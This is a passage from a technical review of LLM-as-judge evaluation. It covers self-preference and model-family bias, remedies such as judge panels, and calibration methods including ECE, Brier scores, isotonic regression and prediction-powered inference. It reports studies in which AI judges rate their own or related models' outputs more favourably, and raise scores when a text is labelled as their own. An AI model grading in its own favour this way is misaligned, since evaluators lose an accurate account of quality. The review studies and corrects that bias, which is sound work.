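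Both results are correlations. A judge may be more likely to claim a program as its own if the program looks correct to it, in which case its approval would cause the apparent recognition. Roytburg and colleagues also reran the summary experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. Against their control, both judges were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's, which suggests there was no self-preference for recognition to cause.

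Another explanation is familiarity. A model usually assigns a higher probability to its own text than to text by others, and Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour probable text, whoever wrote it. They tested this on open models by comparing the perplexity of the two answers in each pair. Most of the judges favoured the more probable answer more strongly than people did. For most of them, the effect was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. GPT-4, which had the largest measured bias, was not tested this way because its text probabilities were unavailable.

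Familiarity could also explain family preference. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the average token in a related model's answer was about twice as probable to the judge as one in an unrelated model's answer. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. They caution that familiarity doesn't necessarily cause 61% of the effect, since whatever makes a text probable might also make it seem good. Familiarity also doesn't explain everything on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was 1.48 even among the quarter of programs most probable to the judges.

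The last explanation is that a model applies the same criteria for quality when it writes and when it judges, as Liu and colleagues suggested for G-Eval. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first says that it can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 goes straight to the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4, acting as judge, chose its own answer. If a model's criteria favor such disclaimers, it will both write them and reward them.

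This explanation seems the most natural, but no experiment here separates it from familiarity, because the same training shapes both which answers a model assigns high probability and which it rates highly. If the explanation is correct, whether a preference is biased or justified also depends on what users want. GPT-4's preference is justified, for example, if they want the disclaimer.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

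*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment that separated authorship from writing style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The ingredients were ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style, so a model's selection contained none of its own wording. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time.

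The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria. Without labels, seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same ratings.

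In the second part, the prompt described a selection, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Judges scored the same selections 0.43 points higher when they were described as the judge's own than when they were described as another model's, and the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges showed this preference. Compared with their scores when there was no label, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections described as its own and barely changed the others, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for selections described as another model's.

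Familiarity can't explain the effect of the labels, because the text was identical. Chae and colleagues also take the first part as evidence against familiarity, but that evidence is less convincing. A model's tendency to choose certain ingredients doesn't necessarily make a shuffled list of them more probable as text.

The label effect appears with research proposals as well as story ingredients. Describing a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall rating by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and its novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility rating by 0.12. Evaluators can easily avoid the effect in an ordinary benchmark by leaving authorship out of the prompt. It is harder to avoid when a model revises its own draft, because the conversation often shows who wrote it.

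### Panels and other remedies

The most obvious remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the candidates. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging, but warns that the bias may persist because different families share training data. Developers also train models on other companies' outputs, so models with different names may be more closely related than they seem.

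A panel of judges from several families is more practical when the candidates include most of the leading models. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges, one per family. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the only judge to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs, it fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the five judges' ratios changed by more than chance could explain.

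The panel's ratio for Llama 4 Maverick's programs was 0.48, well below 1, but the panel probably wasn't prejudiced against Llama. Weaker models tend to make more obvious mistakes, which any judge can catch, so even an unbiased panel wouldn't have a ratio of 1 for every model. Similarly, the ratio of 4.2 for GPT-5 may be partly due to mistakes that are hard to see.

Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their claim that the panel succeeded mainly because it included accurate judges. The analysis relates a panel's make-up to the average ratio of its members when they judge alone, not to the ratio of their joint verdict. The more accurate members also had higher ratios.

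Shared errors also limit panels. On instructions that every model had failed, the five judges' verdicts still agreed more than chance would predict, so they tended to pass the same failures. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports another shared habit. Language models' ratings of an answer's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

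The other limit is that a panel may favour the model families it contains. If each judge favours its own family, a candidate from one of the five families has one judge biased towards it and a candidate from a sixth has none. Judges could skip candidates from their own family, but then different panels would grade different candidates, and some panels would be stricter than others. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one judge related to one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between judges, since removing one family from the balanced panel also changed 2% to 13% of results.

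Evaluators can also drop criteria on which judges disagree. On IFEval, this reduced average self-preference. But it changes what the benchmark measures and may remove important criteria, such as whether a medical reply has the right tone.

Changing the prompt has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four models with a strong bias. Much of the gain came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%.

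Having the judge reason before its verdict is a less reliable remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, but with Roytburg and colleagues' control the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and 1.63 at high effort, though its overall accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. Reasoning can therefore make a judge more accurate without removing its preference for its own answers.

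## Calibration: whether scores and probabilities mean what they say

Even a judge that ignores order, length and authorship can give misleading numbers. People tend to read a score of 4 as a typical human rating, and a probability of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right. A judge is calibrated if such readings are correct. The word has three meanings for a judge, and a judge can be calibrated in one sense but not in another:

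- Its scores match average human ratings, so texts that it gives a 4 have an average human rating of 4.
- Its confidence matches its accuracy, so verdicts to which it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.
- Its spread matches people's disagreement, so if half of people rate a text 2 and half rate it 4, it gives each of those ratings a probability of 0.5.

A judge can rank texts perfectly and fail on all three counts. Suppose ten people rate three summaries from 1 to 5:

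| Summary | People's ratings | Average | Judge's probabilities | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five 2s, five 4s | 3.0 | 0.9 on "1", 0.1 on "2" | 1.1 |
| B | five 3s, five 5s | 4.0 | 0.9 on "2", 0.1 on "3" | 2.1 |
| C | five 4s, five 5s | 4.5 | 0.9 on "3", 0.1 on "4" | 3.1 |

The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as people do, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but its scores are 1.4 to 1.9 points too low. If a 4 is a pass, the judge gives A and B a zero probability of passing, although half of the people pass each of them, and C a 10% probability, although everyone passes it. The standard deviation of the judge's ratings is 0.3 for every summary, compared with 1 for people's ratings of A and B and 0.5 for their ratings of C. Adding 1.7 points to every score would bring the judge within 0.3 points of people's averages but wouldn't widen its spread.

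It isn't obvious that a judge's spread should match people's disagreement. A judge may spread its probability over several ratings because it can't identify the right one, even if every expert would agree on it. On MT-Bench, the spread of judges' ratings only weakly tracked the spread of people's votes. Most calibration research concerns scores and confidence instead.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

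The usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert c_b - a_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ verdicts are in bin $b$, $c_b$ is their average confidence and $a_b$ is the share that are right. Suppose a judge gives 20 verdicts:

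| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0 |

The ECE is (10 × 0.15 + 5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0)/20, or 0.125.

A low ECE doesn't make a judge's confidence useful. This judge is right 14 times out of 20, so if it gave every verdict a confidence of 0.70, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell its reliable verdicts from its unreliable ones. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

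$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and confident mistakes raise it the most. A wrong verdict adds 0.90 to the sum at a confidence of 0.95, but only 0.36 at 0.60. The judge in the table has a Brier score of 0.221, slightly worse than the 0.210 it would get by always giving a confidence of 0.70. If it lowered its confidence to the share of correct verdicts in each bin, its score would fall to 0.200. Its confidence therefore carried some information, but overconfidence raised the score by more than that information lowered it.

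The ECE also needs a lot of verdicts. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives five verdicts with a confidence of 0.80, it will get exactly four right only 41% of the time, so small bins show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance.

### How accurate is a judge's confidence?

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026) compared two ways of getting a probability that answer A is better than answer B. One takes it from the token probabilities when the judge prints "A" or "B". The other asks the judge to state the probability as a number. The table shows the results on 490 pairs:

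| Range | Token probability, average | A was better | Stated probability, average | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

The unweighted average gap over the five ranges is 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. Most of the token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps are 0.29 and 0.37, so their ECE, which weights each range by its number of predictions, would probably be higher than 0.27.

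According to the study, a judge told to print only a letter gives its choice a very high probability even when the choice is wrong, while asking for a probability makes it account for uncertainty. That is plausible, but the stated probabilities aren't reliable either. A was better less often when the judge gave it a probability of about 0.69 than when the judge gave it about 0.43, though the middle ranges contain few pairs, so this could be chance.

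Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, calculated probabilities from scores instead. Eight open-weight judges rated both answers in each pair on six criteria from 1 to 10, in both orders. If $s$ is A's average lead over B, the estimated probability that people prefer A is

$$\sigma(\beta s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}}$$

The number $\beta$ determines how much confidence to place in a one-point lead. Kargi and Salinas fitted it separately for each judge to human votes from Chatbot Arena, and got values from 0.36 to 0.60. A two-point lead gives a probability of 73% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 88% with $\beta = 1$, which involves no fitting.

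Fitting reduced the ECE of the judge Qwen3-32B from 0.14 to 0.03. Across the eight judges, ECE after fitting averaged 0.05 and ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. Judges agreed with people on 53% of the pairs with the smallest leads and 85% of those with leads above four points.

0.05 is probably so much lower than 0.12 or 0.27 mainly because Kargi and Salinas used human votes to correct the probabilities, while the March study left its probabilities uncorrected. Their ECE also covers only pairs for which both the judge and the person picked a winner, and people called about 40% of pairs a tie. A probability of 90% for one answer is misleading if people can't separate the two, but this ECE doesn't count it. The judges, questions and binning also differed, so the figures don't show that scores are a better source of confidence than stated probabilities.

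The fitted $\beta$ worked nearly as well on two other datasets for five of the judges. But on a set of French conversations, a bigger lead barely indicated a more reliable verdict for two Qwen judges, and rescaling can't fix that. One of the two reversed its preference in 47% of pairs when the answers swapped places.

Better probabilities also improve leaderboards. Elo ratings place models on a scale where the difference between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other. The ratings Kargi and Salinas calculated from judges' plain wins and losses differed from ratings based on human votes by 45.9 points on average. Using the fitted probabilities cut the difference to 17.9 points and hardly changed the order of the models. Plain verdicts exaggerate the gaps between models because a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one. Much of the gain may come from treating verdicts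 as less certain, since giving every winner a probability of 0.75 worked about equally well, although the researchers found that number with hindsight.

Typed decision models return probabilities directly, and TypeSafe advertises the probabilities from its model Jev as calibrated. Lukassen and colleagues found that good calibration didn't protect these models from bias. This makes sense because they measured calibration on the original prompts, and a model that is well calibrated on those can still change its verdict when someone adds a cue, such as a claim about what most people prefer. In most of their tests, the cues mainly changed verdicts that the model had been unsure of. A verdict with a probability of 0.95 is therefore probably less likely to change than one with 0.55, even if neither number is exactly right.

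### Good correlation, poor choices

A judge's scores can correlate well with quality over a whole dataset and still be a poor guide to which of several answers to one question is best. In the main experiment of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. But picking the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random picking that always choosing the best answer would have given.

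Both results can hold because, as with the dataset-level correlation described earlier, the judge gets credit for recognising which questions have good answers. The overall correlation $r$ has one part for agreement between questions and one for agreement within them:

$$r = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B_J B_R} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{W_J W_R}$$

Here $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the judge's and the reference's average scores for each question, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between their scores after subtracting each question's average. $B$ and $W$ are the shares of the variance that lie between and within questions, for the judge ($J$) and the reference ($R$).

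In this experiment, differences between questions accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and the correlation within questions was 0.27. The second part of the formula is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the overall correlation comes from agreement about which questions have good answers, which is irrelevant to choosing among answers to the same question. Even a perfect correlation within questions would have raised the overall correlation only to about 0.63.

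The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same question tied in two thirds of cases. When there were only two answers to choose from, comparing them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But in small tests with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer, for both judges tried.

On a sample of 500 questions, the other five judges all had a lower correlation within questions than overall. The gap matters less for a good judge. GPT-5.2 had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within questions, and achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.31 overall and 0.23 within questions, and achieved 19%.

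As on MT-Bench, easy comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. When the study added a deliberately bad answer to each question, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at separating the other four answers. Fitting the scores to the reference without changing their order raised the overall correlation of the five other judges by 23% on average and, as expected, barely changed the quality of their choices.

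### Right order, wrong scale

The opposite problem arises when a judge orders answers reasonably well but is a poor guide to how many are good enough. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested 33 judge configurations on 4,501 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. Each rating came from a worker with experience in the occupation, on a nine-point scale where 7 means usable without edits. Workers accepted 61% of the responses. The judges accepted from 3% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 98% (Llama 3.3 70B), with a median of 44%. A judge's skill at ordering responses was a poor predictor of how closely its acceptance rate matched the workers'. Claude Opus 4.7 and a judge fine-tuned on workers' ratings each put about 60% of pairs in the workers' order, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

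A correct average doesn't guarantee a correct acceptance rate. GPT-OSS 120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted 78% of the responses because its scores were bunched near the threshold. If the goal is an accurate acceptance rate, it makes sense to choose the judge by that accuracy. Lyu and Thompson chose a judge on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The average error in the acceptance rate was 10.5 percentage points when they chose by ordering and 5.8 when they chose by acceptance rate.

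They then tried to correct the scores with isotonic regression, a standard method that replaces each judge score with the average human rating of the texts that received it, adjusting these averages where needed so that a higher score never gets a lower value. For example, suppose that equally many texts received each score from 1 to 5, and that the average human ratings for those scores are 2.0, 3.1, 2.9, 4.0 and 4.2. The averages for scores 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so both become 3.0. The method needs a sample of texts with both a judge score and a human rating.

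Isotonic regression removed nearly all of the average error. On tasks left out of the fitting, the average fitted score was within 0.003 points of the workers' average for every judge with nearly complete results. But the fitted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. The best judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 from always predicting the average rating. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because each response had only one rating and no judge can predict one worker's quirks. The data can't be used to separate the workers' inconsistency from the judge's error.

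Estimating the acceptance rate by counting fitted scores of at least 7 was also unreliable, with a median error of 10.7 percentage points. Suppose 100 responses have a fitted score of 6.5, which is their correct average, and workers gave 55 of them a 7 or higher. Applying the threshold to the fitted score counts all 100 as unacceptable. Fitted averages vary less than individual ratings, so too few of them reach a high threshold.

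The remedy is to fit the quantity one wants to report. When Lyu and Thompson fitted the probability that a worker accepts the response, the error in the overall acceptance rate was at most 0.1 points. However, predicting the same probability for every response, without a judge, did about as well. An accurate overall rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge can distinguish acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

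### Using several criteria, or matching the whole distribution

Isotonic regression can't correct the order of two texts, because it uses only the judge's score. LLM-Rubric (2024), which Kargi and Salinas mention as a related method, predicts human ratings from a judge's answers to several rubric questions. It can learn, for example, that people care more about accuracy than clarity, and then rank a clear but inaccurate text lower. The last stage of RULERS, described earlier, works similarly. These methods also need human ratings of texts that the judge has assessed, and they usually need more ratings as the number of questions grows.

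Quantile matching has a different goal, which is to make the overall distribution of scores look like people's. If $F_J(j)$ is the share of texts that the judge scores at $j$ or below, and $F_H$ is the same for human ratings, the corrected score is

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

Suppose the judge gives 20% of texts a 3, 40% a 4 and 40% a 5, while people give 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 30% a 4 and 10% a 5. Matching the scores by rank turns the judge's 3s, its lowest 20%, into 2s, and its 4s into 3s. Its 5s stay 5s because the method matches the top of one scale to the top of the other. The result still has 40% 5s, compared with 10% from people, because the method can't separate texts that the judge scored the same.

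In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared a version of this method with other repairs, using four main judges and five datasets with five-point scales. This version ranked first overall. Its median error per text was 0.53 points, 31% less than for the raw scores, and its distribution of scores was 28% closer to that of people's scores. Its advantage over the best alternatives was mostly in the distribution, since the lowest median error of any method was 0.52. This is expected, because quantile matching directly minimizes the distance they used to compare distributions. The median rank correlation with people's scores was 0.49 both before and after the repairs.

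A few hundred human ratings seem to be enough for each task, since 200 gave results about as good as all the available ratings. None of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric, presumably because one correction can't fit many different tasks. The formula uses only the two distributions, so the human ratings don't have to cover the same texts the judge scored, as long as both sets of texts come from the same population.

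Matching the distribution of human ratings conflicts with predicting the average human rating for texts with a given judge score. Suppose judge scores and human ratings both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. Texts that the judge scores two standard deviations above the mean will have human ratings only one standard deviation above it on average, but quantile matching will keep them at two. In squared error, the corrected scores would do no better than giving every text the average rating. Quantile matching is therefore suitable for reporting how many texts fall at each level, while isotonic regression is better for estimating how people would rate a particular text.

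Neither method makes the spread of a judge's scores for a text match how much people disagree about it. Matching them would require several human ratings per text, because a single rating can't show whether people disagree.

### Calibration within groups

A judge's confidence can be accurate overall but too high for some groups of cases and too low for others. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are right. It chose the longer answer in 50 cases and was right in 35 of them (70%). It chose the shorter answer in the other 50 and was right in 45 (90%). Its ECE is zero, but it is overconfident when it chooses the longer answer and underconfident when it chooses the shorter one.

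*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats all biases in this way. It considers groups of comparisons, such as those in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own model family. It defines the bias in each group as the largest gap, at any level of confidence, between the judge's average confidence and people's preferences. Its method, CallM, uses multicalibration, which adjusts the judge's probabilities until these gaps are small in many groups at once. This can also improve accuracy, because the verdict changes when a correction moves a probability past 0.5. CallM reduced the gaps and improved the judges' predictions on five benchmarks.

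CallM needs a set of comparisons with human preferences, plus a numerical representation of the texts, such as embeddings from a language model. The study proves that the correction limits the bias even in groups that users don't name, provided that the representation captures the judge's errors there. The guarantee is stronger for named groups.

Dividing comparisons into many groups can leave few human labels for each. The study's example divides them into two groups by position, three by length and four by model family, which makes 24 combinations. With five levels of confidence there are 120, so 500 human votes would average only about four each. The method can share information between groups, but it can't reveal much about a rare combination.

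Human preference is also the standard here, so CallM can't remove a bias that people share, such as a taste for padded answers.

### Putting different questions on one scale

Item response models come from educational testing, where they make the results of different exams comparable by using questions that the exams share. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, applied one to search results. Their judge compared documents found for the same query, which gives a detailed ranking but no common scale, because the best document for one query may be worse than the tenth best for another. The judge therefore also checked each document against the same five yes-or-no criteria. The model's probability that a document with relevance $\theta$ meets criterion $c$ is

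$$\sigma\big(\gamma_c(\theta - \beta_c)\big)$$

where $\beta_c$ is the criterion's difficulty and $\gamma_c$ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Answering the query directly had a difficulty of 0.71, and treating the topic in depth had a difficulty of 4.12. A document with a relevance of 2 has an 82% chance of meeting the easier criterion and a 19% chance of meeting the harder one.

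The difficulties are the same for every query, so the model can shift and stretch each query's scores until they predict which criteria its documents meet. A given score then means the same thing for every query. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

This method learns from the judge's own answers to the criteria, so fitting it requires no human labels. The ECE against those answers fell from 0.371 to 0.017, but that shows only that the model predicts the judge well. If the judge is too lenient, the scale will be too, and you can detect this only by comparing with human grades. Against 7,080 grades from 46 people, the ECE was 0.054, which is good and much stronger evidence of calibration.

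Schmidt and colleagues' method never changes the order of the documents for a single query, so it can't help choose the best one. It improves comparisons between queries, which is useful for setting a single relevance threshold or combining results. The criteria were about search, and chat replies would need different ones.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Evaluators often need only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people would accept. Prediction-powered inference estimates it by combining a judge's verdicts on many replies with human verdicts on a few. In the form that Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, use, the estimate is

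$$\lambda \bar{J} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i - \lambda j_i\right)$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the judge's average over the large set, and $h_i$ and $j_i$ are the human and judge verdicts on the $n$ replies in the small one. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 5,000 replies. People check another 100 replies, drawn at random from the same source, and accept 70 of them, while the judge accepts 82. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.82), or 68%. The judge's acceptance rate was 12 points too high on the 100 replies people checked, so the method subtracts 12 points from its rate on the 5,000.

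The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual replies. Suppose that in the sample, the judge accepts 14 replies that people reject and rejects 2 that people accept. Its standard error is then about 3.9 points, compared with 4.6 for the human sample alone. Without a judge, people would have to check about 141 replies to get the same precision. A weight of about 0.7 lowers the standard error slightly, to 3.7 points, and gives an estimate of 68.6%.

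The correction works even if the judge is uncalibrated, as long as people check a random sample of replies. If they check only the replies that look doubtful, they will measure the judge's error on those and wrongly apply it to the rest.

Divekar and Majumder tested the method on a shopping search engine, estimating the share of the top four results that were relevant. With 30 queries labelled by people, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 300 more queries reduced it to 3.45, but with 60,000 more queries it was 4.45 again. More unlabelled queries shouldn't make a well-weighted estimate worse. Each figure comes from 50 repeated samples and is uncertain by about 10%, so the true gain from the 300 queries may be less than one point.

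A judge can also reduce the standard error only so far, however many texts it assesses. If its verdicts explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in people's verdicts, even the best weight cannot bring the standard error below $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times its value without the judge. In the example with 100 replies, $R^2$ is about 0.36, so the error can fall by about 20%. For the judges in Lyu and Thompson's study, $R^2$ was at most 0.085, so the error can fall by only about 4%.
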